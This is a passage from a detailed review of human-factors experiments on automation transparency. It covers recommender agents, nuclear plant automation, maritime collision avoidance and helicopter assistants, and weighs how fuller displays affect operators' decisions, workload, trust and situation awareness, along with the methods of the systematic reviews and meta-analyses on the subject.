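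Correct use had a stricter meaning in this experiment, however. Participants had to choose the right plan and also judge correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The medium-transparency display gave only final scores, so participants had to do the sums themselves to check them. The high-transparency display listed each adjustment, which made accuracy much easier to judge. Some of the 6-point gain may therefore come from better judgments of accuracy rather than better choices of plan.

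People with the fuller display still accepted some bad advice. They rejected 76 per cent of the bad advice from the less reliable agent, but only 65 per cent from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues think people looked less carefully at the display when the agent had a good record. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The difference had a p-value of .02, apparently from a one-sided test (a two-sided test gives about .04), and the test for whether transparency changed the effect of reliability was not significant (p = .12). The more reliable agent also gave each person at most 12 bad recommendations, so one extra mistake could change someone's score by 8 percentage points or more.

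The trust ratings are more informative than those in the robot mule experiments, because here the agent's reliability varied. People trusted the more reliable agent more, rating the 90 per cent reliable one at 3.1 out of 5 and the 65 per cent reliable one at 2.3. The display made no significant difference to these ratings, so showing the agent's reasoning did not raise trust in the less reliable agent.

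### Confidence in the advice and doubts about particular facts

The confidence experiment mainly tested whether an agent should state how sure it is. For about half the participants, the Recommender described itself as "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. Participants learned in training that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent, and the advice was right that often. The other participants saw no confidence rating.

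The ratings made no overall difference. Correct use was 89 per cent with them and 88 without, and correct rejection was 72 per cent with them and 73 without. Decision times, workload and trust did not differ significantly either.

People did pay attention to the ratings, though. The table covers only the 67 participants who saw them.

| Measure | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
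| Correct use | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Decision time | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

When the Recommender was less confident, people took longer and rejected more of its advice, both good and bad, but they were not significantly better at telling which advice was bad. The researchers had hoped that a low confidence rating would prompt people to look for the mistake in the bar graph. The rating should then have helped most with the high-transparency display, but it did not.

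The ratings also could not have helped much. By the same model as before, someone with a d′ of about 2 who used them perfectly would make only one or two more correct choices per 100. Even the less confident advice was right more than half the time, so rejecting it automatically would have been a mistake. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast this with an experiment on aircraft icing by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which confidence information helped pilots avoid bad advice. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only a quarter of the time, so pilots could do well by doing the opposite.

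An operator can't tell what to check from a rating of "somewhat confident", but can from a statement that the agent is uncertain how fog will affect a vehicle's speed. An agent that has overlooked something may also be confident but wrong, and the researchers warn that a high rating would then make matters worse.

The Army's multi-vehicle results favour showing specific doubts, but those displays also added other information. No experiment in the Loft group's series has directly compared showing specific doubts with showing an overall confidence rating. A fair test would give one group an overall rating and mark the doubtful bar on the graph for another, with the same agent making the same mistakes for both groups.

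Overall ratings may help busy people more. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that participants also had another task in earlier experiments where graded alarms improved performance. Someone with several other things to watch might reasonably accept the highly confident advice and save their attention for the rest.

### Letting people choose how much to see

If people ignore information they didn't request, letting them request it might help. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* reports two experiments in which participants could choose between the low and high-transparency displays in one set of missions. They also used each display without a choice. The Recommender was right 80 per cent of the time.

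People asked for the fuller display on only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, even though it required only the effort of reading it. They chose it more often for missions they expected to be difficult. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never chose it. Having the choice did not improve accuracy over either fixed display, and in the first experiment people rated their workload higher when they could choose.

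The fixed displays also produced weaker results than usual. Correct use was higher with the high-transparency display in both experiments, rising from 88 to 92 per cent in the first. Correct rejection did not change significantly, and participants were not significantly better overall at telling good advice from bad.

Practice may be part of the explanation. In the second experiment, participants used one type of display in each of three blocks of 50 missions. In the first block, accuracy and decision times were similar for people using either of the two fixed displays, but in the last block, people using the fuller one were faster and better at distinguishing good advice from bad (d = 0.66 and 0.60, both medium effects). Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people need consistent practice to learn how to use the extra information. If so, short experiments may underestimate its benefits,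 and operators who try a new display only briefly may find that it just adds clutter.

The benefit may also depend on the person. The researchers mention unpublished data in which higher transparency helped people more if they were good at focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions.

Because these results were weaker than the group's earlier ones, the researchers pooled six of their experiments. Across the six, the high-transparency display improved correct use and sensitivity, but not correct rejection. It also made decisions faster, lowered workload ratings and raised trust in the experiments that measured these outcomes separately for each display.

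The pooled result is useful but probably a little too favourable. The four earlier experiments in the pool all showed better sensitivity with the fuller display. Bhaskara and colleagues found worse sensitivity in 2021, and Loft and colleagues found no gain in accuracy, so the pool appears to exclude both experiments. There may be a good reason to leave them out, such as differences in the task, but they are the group's least encouraging results on accuracy, and including them would probably have reduced the average benefit.

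### Faster decisions usually came with lower workload

Decision time and rated workload can change independently. A display that replaces mental arithmetic on six numbers with a worked answer could make decisions slower but easier, because reading the answer takes time but less effort. A dense screen could instead speed up decisions while requiring more concentration.

Neither pattern occurred clearly in these experiments. The table shows the results for people using the more transparent of two displays. The last row comes from *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), in which people saw the display's information both with and without a recommendation.

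| Experiment | People | Correct use | Correct rejection | Decision time | Workload | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (medium to high) | 193 | 88% to 94% | No significant change | 18.0 to 13.5 seconds | 58 to 53 out of 100 | No significant change |
| Confidence (low to high) | 131 | 86% to 91% | 72% to 73% | 11.7 to 10.7 seconds | 4.5 to 4.2 out of 10 | 2.4 to 2.6 |
| Choice of display, first experiment (low to high) | 73 | 88% to 92% | No significant change | No significant change | Not measured separately | Not measured separately |
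| Choice of display, second experiment (low to high) | 88 | Higher | No significant change | Faster | No significant change | No significant change |
| With and without advice (medium to high) | 142 | Overall accuracy: no significant change | Included in overall accuracy | 19.9 to 15.7 seconds | 59 to 53 out of 100 | 2.1 to 2.6 |

Workload and decision time fell together in three of the experiments and never moved in opposite directions, which fits the idea that the display saves people work. In the Army's second multi-vehicle experiment, by contrast, the fullest display slowed decisions. Gegoff and colleagues think format explains the difference, because their bars and symbols are quicker to take in than the written explanations and complex graphics in some earlier experiments.

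But in the experiment with and without advice, the high-transparency display saved time and reduced workload relative to the medium display, not relative to having no added information. People who saw no added information made correct decisions in 14.2 seconds and rated their workload at 51. The figures were 15.7 seconds and 53 with the high-transparency display, and 19.9 seconds and 59 with the medium display.

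The medium display may be the worst of the three because it prompts people to check the agent's scores without giving them enough information to do it. They can see that the Recommender scored the aircraft at 18 minutes, but they have to work out whether that accounts for the storm. Showing more of the agent's working removes that step. If this is right, workload doesn't rise steadily with the amount of information, and a partial explanation can be more tiring than a full one or none.

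An extra task may also help explain the slower decisions. After each mission, only the people who saw the added information had to say whether it was accurate. They probably checked it while choosing a vehicle, which may account for some of their extra time. Operators who have to judge whether an agent's information is accurate might be similarly slow, while those who only have to pick a plan might not be.

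The same experiment tested whether recommendations discourage people from thinking. Without a recommendation, people judged the accuracy of the information slightly better (94 per cent compared with 93) but chose the right vehicle less often (85 per cent compared with 89). The added information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. However, the benefit did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = .28), so this is weak evidence that the information and the recommendation need to appear together.

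### Independent tests and the missing awareness measures

The series comes from one group and used mostly young participants and one type of task, so results from elsewhere are valuable. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) used an imperfect decision aid in a simplified ship collision-avoidance task. In the first experiment, some participants learned from the instructions which features of the situation the aid used. These participants followed its advice more and performed better. This resembles the Loft group's finding that transparency makes people more willing to accept advice, although here participants got the information before the task, and it added nothing to the screen.

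Gegoff and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a simulated swarm of vehicles, in which transparency improved accuracy and trust whether the agent was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. These studies are not exact replications, and neither shows that transparency specifically helps people reject bad advice.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft acknowledge that they did not measure situation awareness. The experiments on reliability, choice of display and recommendations did not measure it either, and the main results for risk and time pressure do not include it. As in the Army's multi-vehicle experiments, better choices are only indirect evidence of situation awareness.

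The group's closest measure to an awareness probe was a question about whether the Recommender's information was accurate. In the experiment with and without advice, the display disappeared before people answered, much as in a freeze probe. People answered no more accurately with the high-transparency display than with the medium one. But this was a single yes-or-no question about the agent, and people answered it correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, so a better display could not have improved accuracy much.

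Proper situation awareness probes would not be hard to add to this kind of task. Xu, Yu and colleagues, in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, set out to measure both awareness and workload with an assistant that assigns unmanned vehicles. If probes in the Loft group's task showed that people with the fuller display chose better but knew less about the map, that would mean they were relying on the Recommender's graph instead of understanding the mission themselves.

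## Tests with nuclear operators, ship navigators and pilots

The Army laboratory and Loft's group mostly tested students on simplified tasks they had just learned. Professional operators already understand the system they supervise, have habits formed on older displays, and rarely deal with one recommendation at a time. A display that helps students might help professionals less, or more because they know what to do with the information.

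Results from tests with professionals are mixed. Nuclear operators did better when they could see what individual pieces of automation were doing, but not when they had extra displays about an agent that was running the plant. A fuller display appears to have improved ship navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. The published conclusion of a recent experiment with Army aviators is that transparency did harm, but most of the published scores suggest that it helped.

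### Hidden automation in nuclear plants

Operations and maintenance are the largest running cost at many US nuclear plants, and the plants' owners see automation as a way to reduce it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes two kinds of software under development. One diagnoses faults and recommends responses. The other replaces paper procedures, keeps track of the operators' place in them and checks that they are working on the right component. It is unclear how much operators need to know about how either kind works.

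Designers could also let fail-safe automation run unseen, so that operators have more capacity for other work. Engineers in some fields call this transparency too, because users can focus on the task without noticing the machine. Boeing's developers chose this approach for MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the 737 MAX, and Skraaning and colleagues treat the aircraft's fatal accidents as a failure of transparency. MCAS performed one narrow function in the background and made no recommendations to the pilots. Much of the automation in a nuclear plant is similar.

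Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested this background automation in the first two of three experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. Licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which models the whole plant. The automation included interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions are met, and controllers, which keep a reading such as a water level close to a set value. Other devices protected equipment or ran a fixed sequence of steps.

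Suppose an operator tries to start a pump and nothing happens, because an interlock requires a valve to be open first. On a traditional display, the operator sees a stopped pump and may suspect a broken motor. A more transparent display could mark the interlock beside the pump and show that the closed valve is the cause.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a literature review, describe what the crews saw and how they did. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, and separate screens gave more detail about controllers and programs. The crews also received verbal messages about what the automation was doing.

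| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Individual components | An agent that carries out procedures |
| Operators' job | Run the plant and respond to upsets | Watch the agent and step in when it is interrupted |
| Where the added information appeared | Beside the components, on detail screens and in messages | On two dedicated agent displays |
| Awareness | Self-ratings unchanged in 1, higher in 2 | No change on questions about the plant |
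| Workload | Lower in both | No change |
| Performance | Faster responses, more deviations detected, more goals achieved | No gain in goals achieved, fewer deviations detected |

In the first of the two component experiments, messages told operators which equipment had failed but not why, and awareness ratings did not change. In the second, some messages also gave the cause, and operators who received those rated their awareness higher than operators who heard only what had failed or heard nothing. As in the first convoy experiment, giving the reason seems to be what helped.

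These awareness results come from SART, a self-rating technique, so they show that operators felt better informed, not that they knew more. The workload result overlaps with them because Skraaning and Jamieson measured workload as perceived task complexity, which is also one of the demands that SART subtracts from understanding. A display that makes the plant seem simpler can therefore improve both scores. Faster responses and better detection of deviations are stronger evidence, because operators can't produce them just by feeling more confident.

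### When an agent ran the plant

In the third experiment, a software agent carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold while the crew supervised. With the less transparent version, operators had to work out the agent's progress from the plant's readings. The transparent version added two displays showing the agent's current step, upcoming actions, alerts and past actions.

This is much closer to the agents in the Army experiments, and the benefits disappeared. Operators achieved no more of their goals, rated their own performance no higher and reported the same workload. They also detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. In Loft and colleagues' experiment on risk, people with more transparency also checked less, but the display had already done the calculations for them and their decisions didn't get worse. Because the nuclear operators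 also missed more deviations, their reduced checking looks more like complacency, or like attention moving from the plant to the agent's displays.

Operators' awareness of the plant did not change either. Skraaning and Jamieson measured it with the Process Overview Measure, a set of questions about how plant readings have been changing. A display of the agent's steps answers few of these questions directly, so operators may have known more about the agent without the test detecting it. But an operator who has to take over needs to know the state of the plant, so a display that improves only knowledge of the agent would be a modest success.

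Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the transparency principle from components to agents. The caution is reasonable, but the experiments don't show that the type of automation caused the difference in results. The information about components appeared partly beside the equipment operators were already watching, whereas the agent's information was on separate screens. The operators' job also changed, from running the plant to watching the agent run it. People who are only watching may pay less attention, whatever the display shows.

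A fairer test would keep the same agent and change only the layout. One group of crews would see the agent's current step and reason next to the pump or valve it was operating, a second would see the same facts on a separate screen, and a third would see no added information. If the first group did better than the second, the separate screens were probably the problem in the third experiment. If neither did better than the third group, agents really would be harder to make transparent than components.

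The displays in the nuclear experiments followed a general principle that operators should be able to see what automation is doing, rather than the SAT model's three levels. Skraaning and colleagues argued in 2020 that it was premature to treat the SAT model as validated, partly because designers had interpreted its levels differently across interfaces. The third experiment is therefore evidence against one way of displaying an agent, but only indirect evidence against the model.

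### Navigators supervising automatic collision avoidance

Developers of autonomous ships expect people ashore to supervise vessels and take over when something unexpected happens. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe and colleagues (2023) identify avoiding collisions and groundings as a key difficulty, because no navigators would be on board to judge the risk as they do now. A supervisor has to understand both the traffic and the ship's planned response to it.

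Suppose an automated ship is crossing paths with a ferry on its starboard side. Under the international collision rules, the automated ship normally has to give way. If it holds its course, the supervisor needs to find out quickly whether it has failed to detect the ferry, has miscalculated the distance, or is due to turn in two minutes, because each calls for a different response. A display of only the planned route would show the turn, but not whether the ship had detected the ferry.

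Van de Merwe's doctoral dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how the researchers decided what to show. They observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information is needed to avoid collisions, then developed the interface in workshops with five navigators. They organised the display in layers based on a model of how people process information. Such layers might show that the system has detected the crossing ferry, how it rates the risk, and which manoeuvre it has chosen.

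The final experiment tested 34 navigators in realistic traffic situations, varying the complexity of the situations and the transparency of the display. Transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. The dissertation concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe supervision, so transparency presumably improved awareness.

The navigator study is probably the best evidence to set against the third nuclear experiment. In both, professionals supervised an agent that made its own decisions. But the navigators' agent dealt with one type of problem, and the researchers had built the display around what navigators need to know to solve it. Starting up a reactor involves many systems over a long period, so a list of the agent's steps shows less directly whether anything is wrong.

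Transparency may slow navigators down even when their workload ratings don't change. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite the navigation research when they advise care with transparency in time-critical decisions. How much a delay matters depends on the traffic. Two ships that approach head-on at 15 knots each close the distance between them by about 150 metres every ten seconds. A supervisor who needs ten extra seconds to read a display has time for that when the ships are five miles apart, but perhaps not in a narrow channel. Someone who supervises several ships would face the delay for each one.

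### A helicopter agent that adapts to workload

An agent that adapts to the operator's workload changes its behaviour when the operator is busiest and has least time to find out why. *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent* (Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues, 2018) studied an artificial co-pilot for military helicopter missions that adjusted how much it helped according to the crew's workload. The researchers worried that people would struggle to form a stable understanding of an assistant that kept changing how much it did. Awareness improved when the agent communicated more about its behaviour, in a more human-like way.

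In *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application*, Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020) applied the SAT model to a similar agent, which helped a helicopter crew manage the aircraft's systems and plan missions that also involved unmanned vehicles. Added symbols showed which events had led the agent to step in, what it predicted would happen and how uncertain it was.

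The agent might assign a drone to scout a landing site while the crew is on a radio call. Without an explanation, the crew may think someone entered a wrong command. If a symbol links the assignment to the unscouted site, they can see why the agent acted and return to the call.

In Roth and colleagues' study, freeze probes showed better awareness with the transparent version, both for managing systems and for planning. Participants also needed less time to judge whether the agent's plans were valid, according to van de Merwe and colleagues' review. In the second IMPACT experiment, by contrast, decisions were slower when the display included predictions and uncertainty. Roth and colleagues' participants were looking for violations of constraints they already knew, and symbols may have helped them find the relevant part of a plan faster.

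Probe scores improved, but self-ratings of awareness on SART did not. The review suggests that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than awareness itself. The component experiments in the nuclear simulator used only SART, so probes might have given different awareness results, in either direction.

Roth and colleagues' experiment is sometimes useful as evidence about realistic tasks, but it isn't good evidence about professionals, because the review doesn't list it among the four experiments that used subject-matter experts. Another experiment had airline pilots act as ground operators and check an automated planner's suggestions for diverting aircraft to other airports, but the review reports no situation awareness result for it.

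In both helicopter experiments, people also rated the agent as more human-like, and Brand and colleagues had deliberately made it communicate that way. This doesn't undermine the probe results, since an agent's manner doesn't tell anyone what it is about to do. It is more of a problem for the trust results, as it was with the robot mule.

### Army aviators and a workload panel

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. In a simple desktop simulation, the aviators had to do four jobs at once. They kept a moving circle on a target, pressed buttons when lights came on, changed radio settings when they heard their call sign, and kept two fuel tanks near a set level.

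An automated assistant could take over any of the four jobs when it estimated that the aviator was overloaded. It based this estimate on the combination of tasks under way, not on direct measurements of the aviator. In one version, the aviator saw only switches that showed which jobs were automated. The transparent version added a panel with a graph of estimated workload and the thresholds at which the assistant would act. This version also let aviators adjust how the assistant made decisions, so it gave them some control as well as information.

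The researchers also varied who decided on handovers between the aviator and the assistant. In voluntary handovers, the assistant suggested automating a job and the aviator decided. In forced handovers, the assistant took the job or gave it back without the aviator's approval. Each aviator completed a ten-minute run in each of the four combinations, during which the simulation froze for questions about perception, comprehension and projection.

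The table gives the averages. Probe scores run from 0 to 1. Vogl and colleagues printed the last two rows as negative numbers so that higher values would mean more workload. The table shows them in their original direction, in which higher is better.

| Measure | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
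| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload rated during the run (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for responding to lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and lowered awareness, and they recommend leaving it hidden during most operational flying. The scores don't support the claim about workload. Neither of the two workload ratings differed significantly between displays, nor did pupil size or heart rate variability. Only multitasking efficiency and the score for responding to lights differed significantly, and if the printed table is right, both were better with the panel. The researchers may have forgotten, when interpreting these two scores, that they had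 reversed them.

Averaged over both types of handover, NASA-TLX workload was 61.4 without the panel and 61.0 with it. The margin of error is about 3 points if each person's ratings in different conditions were moderately correlated, as is usual. An increase of 5 points would then be unlikely, whereas the convoy and early squad member experiments could not rule one out.

The awareness results are harder to interpret. Comprehension was significantly lower with the panel (p = .006), mostly when handovers were forced. Projection differed much more (p < .001), but the printed averages are higher with the panel, while Vogl and colleagues describe them as lower. For questions with a numerical answer, they define the score as the percentage deviation from the true value. If they never converted those deviations into accuracy, a high score would mean a large error, and their description of the result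 would be correct. But they also state that higher scores always mean better awareness.

The spread of the projection scores is also odd. With no panel and forced handovers, the average is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.41. On a scale from 0 to 1, that much spread is possible only if nearly everyone scored either 0 or 1. For example, five of the 24 aviators scoring 1 and the rest scoring 0 would produce it. Scores in the other conditions varied much less. The aviators may therefore not have answered the same number or kind of projection questions in every condition, which would make the comparison unfair whichever direction is correct.

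The questions were also only loosely related to flying. One projection question was how many seconds remained until the next prompt to rate workload, and one comprehension question was which jobs had been automated during the previous round. Pilots would remember a handover better if they had made it themselves, which may be why average comprehension was 0.84 with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced ones. That difference is larger than the panel's effect on comprehension, and it suggests that asking operators before the automation acts can keep them informed without adding anything to the screen.

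Until the researchers resolve the contradictions, the experiment is decent evidence that the panel did not make the task feel harder, but poor evidence on whether it affected awareness. The experiment gives little support to the recommendation to hide the panel.

### Do results from students carry over?

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that studies with experts in more realistic tasks have generally found better performance with transparency. The nuclear component experiments and the navigation experiment broadly fit this pattern. But only four of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used subject-matter experts, and two of those four counted car drivers as experts.

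Professionals may gain less than beginners from some of the information in a transparency display, because they can often work out from a few readings what a beginner would have to be told. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, which did not test transparency, skilled operators averaged 79 on freeze probes and beginners 72. Information that helps students in an experiment may therefore be obvious to control-room operators and only take up space on their displays.

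However, professionals' experience with a plant or a ship does not extend to the agent. A navigator with 20 years at sea knows when a ship should give way, but not whether the software has detected a nearby ferry. Professionals may therefore benefit less than students from basic facts about the situation, but just as much from information about the agent's reasoning and uncertainty. They may even benefit more, because they can recognise faulty reasoning. For example, if the agent predicts light traffic in a strait, a navigator who works there every week might have grounds to disagree that a student would lack.

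Familiarity with older displays could hide such a benefit, because operators who have used one layout for years may do worse at first with a better one. The students in the Loft group's experiment on choosing displays had no old habits to unlearn, yet they still needed practice before the fuller display helped.

Professional experience also doesn't guarantee familiarity with the experimental task. Vogl and colleagues' aviators were expert pilots, but like students, they had to learn the desktop simulation and pass a test on it. Their results are better evidence of how experienced, motivated adults handle four simple tasks than of how pilots use a cockpit display. The nuclear experiments are a better guide to real work because both the participants and the task were realistic.

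The type of decision also differs. In most student experiments, people accepted or rejected separate recommendations, so the researchers could count how often they accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that experts more often supervise automation and intervene when necessary. A nuclear operator may watch a start-up for an hour without receiving a recommendation, so the main student finding, that people accept more good advice with a fuller display, doesn't directly apply to that job. The related skill is noticing problems without a prompt, which got worse in the third nuclear experiment.

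Professionals are hard to recruit for realistic tests, and when they work in crews, some measures give only one value per crew. Nine crews of three, for example, would provide 27 workload ratings but only nine response times. An experiment in which 34 people each use two displays has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If the same 34 people were split into two groups, the difference would have to be about twice as large to have the same chance of being detected. Changing only the transparency is also difficult in a realistic simulator, because a new display usually brings a new layout, new messages and sometimes a different division of work.

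None of these experiments compared professionals and students on the same task with the same displays, so differences between their results could come from the people, the task or the display design. Ship navigation would be a practical setting for this comparison. Cadets know the collision rules but have little experience at sea, and they could supervise the same traffic situations as experienced navigators. If extra layers raised only the cadets' probe scores, that would suggest that student experiments overstate the benefit. If both groups' scores rose but only the navigators caught more of the system's mistakes, experiments with students alone would not show the most important benefit.

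## What the systematic reviews and meta-analyses concluded

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites three reviews for the view that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing their decisions or raising their workload ratings. Another meta-analysis could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The reviews differ partly because they included different experiments and combined the results differently. Some mainly counted significant findings, while others averaged effect sizes.

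### Two reviews of five studies

The earliest of the three reviews, by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft (2020), compared the main theories of transparency and the results of five experimental studies. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, it found emerging evidence that people use automation more accurately when it is more transparent, possible evidence of better awareness, and a possible increase in workload, based on pupil size in one study. More information did not consistently produce better results.

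Three years earlier, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) had found no effect on workload. That review also covered five studies, all involving the Army laboratory: the two IMPACT experiments, one with the robot mule, the convoy work with RoboLeader, and one on planning routes for a team of soldiers. For workload, it considered only NASA-TLX ratings. A display can change pupil size without changing how hard people say the task was, so the two reviews don't contradict each other on workload.

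The 2017 review also warned that too much information may overwhelm operators, but the evidence is weak. One source is RoboLeader's time of report, which may have been ambiguous rather than excessive. Another is the soldier-team study, where participants had to reach a destination using as few resources as possible. In its second experiment, fuel use fell when the display gave the agent's reasoning but rose again when it added predictions. Battery use did not follow this pattern.

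The third source is the robot mule experiment, where the prediction display significantly improved awareness but the full display did not. Bhaskara took this as support for the idea that more information is not always better. But nobody reported that the full display was significantly worse than the prediction display. For example, if one display raises scores by 10 points and another by 8, and the margin of error for each gain is 9, only the first gain is significant, even though the two differ by only 2 points.

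### Seventeen studies and three kinds of job

van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed papers published between January 2000 and January 2021. To qualify, a paper had to compare degrees of transparency in a safety-critical setting and measure awareness, workload or performance. The search returned 1,714 results. The reviewers read 59 papers in full and kept 17, the oldest from 2014. Their rules excluded technical reports and studies that measured only trust.

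They sorted the studies by the operator's task instead of pooling the results, because some papers gave full statistics and others gave almost none. In the table, they counted a study as "better" if it reported an improvement on at least one measure or in one of its experiments.

| Operator's job | Studies | Awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject proposals | 6 | Better in the one study that measured it | No change found | Better acceptance and rejection in three, no effect in one |
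| Supervise and step in | 5 | Better in three, unchanged in one | Lower in three, higher in one | Mostly better, but worse with the nuclear start-up agent |
| Only monitor | 6 | Better in one, unchanged in three | Higher in one, lower in one, otherwise unchanged | Unchanged in the one study that measured it |

Nine of the 17 studies measured awareness, and five of those nine found some improvement. But two of the five are papers by the same group on supervising drones, and the reviewers describe their results together. The nine studies also measured awareness in different ways. Some used freeze probes, which pause the task to ask people factual questions about it, while others asked people to rate their own awareness or their confidence in it.

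The table also shows that researchers have rarely tested the whole argument for transparency, which is that a display raises awareness and greater awareness improves decisions. Researchers usually measured decisions but not awareness when people had to act on an agent's proposals. They measured awareness more often in studies where people only watched, but those studies offered little performance to measure.

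Only five of the 17 studies measured awareness, workload and performance together. In three of them, at least some of the experiments found better performance without lower awareness or higher workload. One of those three, the nuclear study, also found worse detection of problems in its experiment with a start-up agent. The remaining two of the five found no gain in performance, and one of them found higher workload.

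The reviewers call the effect of transparency on awareness and performance promising, and conclude that transparency adds no workload when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise an agent. "Promising" is reasonable for performance. It is also about right for awareness when people supervise an agent, but a single study is too little to support it when they respond to proposals.

### Which experiments recur

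Three of the five studies in the 2017 review reappear among the 17, sometimes through a different paper. Both reviews include the two IMPACT experiments. Both also include the four-display robot mule study, assuming the laboratory's 2016 and 2017 papers describe the same experiment. Their shared conclusion that transparency improves decisions is therefore based partly on the same evidence.

The overlap matters most for the claim that people become better at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Van de Merwe and colleagues base that claim on three studies: the two closely related IMPACT experiments and the Recommender experiment that Bhaskara and others published in 2021.

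The reviewers count that third experiment as an improvement and report that no study found less accurate decisions. But Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft later summarized the same experiment as showing that people rejected bad advice less often as transparency increased. Both accounts could be right if one addition to the display helped and another hurt. In that case, a review that records only one overall result for each study would miss the harm.

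The review's 17 studies don't include the convoy experiments. The fullest account of those experiments is a technical report, which the review's rules excluded, and the shorter conference papers aren't in the final sample either. One of the missing studies is the Army experiment in which people accepted more bad advice when RoboLeader gave a time of report along with its reasons. The review therefore found no harmful effects on decisions partly because of which studies it included.

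Another pair of reviews, both published in 2020, overlaps. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft covered five studies, as did Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson in a review of transparency models. Two studies appear in both reviews, so together they cover eight. Their conclusions differed in emphasis. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft saw emerging evidence of more accurate use, while Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson called the attempts to validate the models incomplete or inconclusive, partly because researchers had interpreted the SAT levels differently.

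### Counting results and averaging effects

The simplest way to summarise experiments is vote counting, which means tallying how many found a significant benefit, how many found significant harm and how many found neither. It works badly when experiments are small, because small experiments often miss real effects.

Suppose a display raises scores by 0.4 standard deviations, and ten laboratories each test it by comparing two groups of 20 people. Each experiment has only about a 23 per cent chance of finding a significant difference, so on average two or three laboratories would report a benefit and seven or eight no effect. A reviewer who went by the majority would conclude that the display doesn't work. If a hundred laboratories ran the same experiment, about 77 would report no effect, and the reviewer would be even more likely to reach that wrong conclusion.

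A meta-analysis combines the sizes of the differences instead. It first puts each result on a common scale, such as Cohen's d:

d = (mean with fuller display − mean with simpler display) / standard deviation

It then takes a weighted average:

average d = Σ(w × d) / Σw, where w = 1 / (v + τ²)

Here v is the uncertainty in one experiment's result, which is larger for small experiments, and τ² is how much the true effect varies between experiments. In the example, τ² is zero because every laboratory tests the same display. If the ten results average 0.4, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.6, which shows a clear benefit even though the vote count of the same data went against the display.

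Vote counting tends to make displays look as if they add no workload. If a display added 5 points to NASA-TLX ratings, and ratings varied about as much as they did in the first convoy experiment, an experiment with two groups of 20 would detect the increase only about one time in five. Most such experiments would therefore report no significant increase. Ruling out an increase of that size requires an equivalence test.

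An average across experiments will be too high if researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, and it may not describe any of the displays well if they differ a lot. Suppose the average is still 0.4 but the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 across displays. With ten experiments of the same size, the confidence interval for the average would run from about 0.1 to 0.7. The prediction interval, which estimates the true effect of the next display, would run from about −0.4 to 1.2, so a new display could do harm even though transparency would help on average.

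### The meta-analyses

In July 2023, Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a statistical review of 81 studies, the largest of these reviews, covering performance, workload, trust and awareness. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) describes the review's statistical claims as partial and notes that it doesn't specify a basis for comparing the studies. This is a serious concern with so many studies, because an average can combine results from a display that adds one icon with results from one that adds reasons, predictions and uncertainty.

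Rajabiyazdi tried to avoid this in a meta-analysis for her doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto. She screened 660 articles on transparency and another 629 from reference lists, and found 46 experiments that met her criteria. Eligible experiments had to be randomised, put people in a situation with uncertainty and something at stake, and vary how much information the automation disclosed. She then grouped the displays by whether they added one, two, or more than two types of information.

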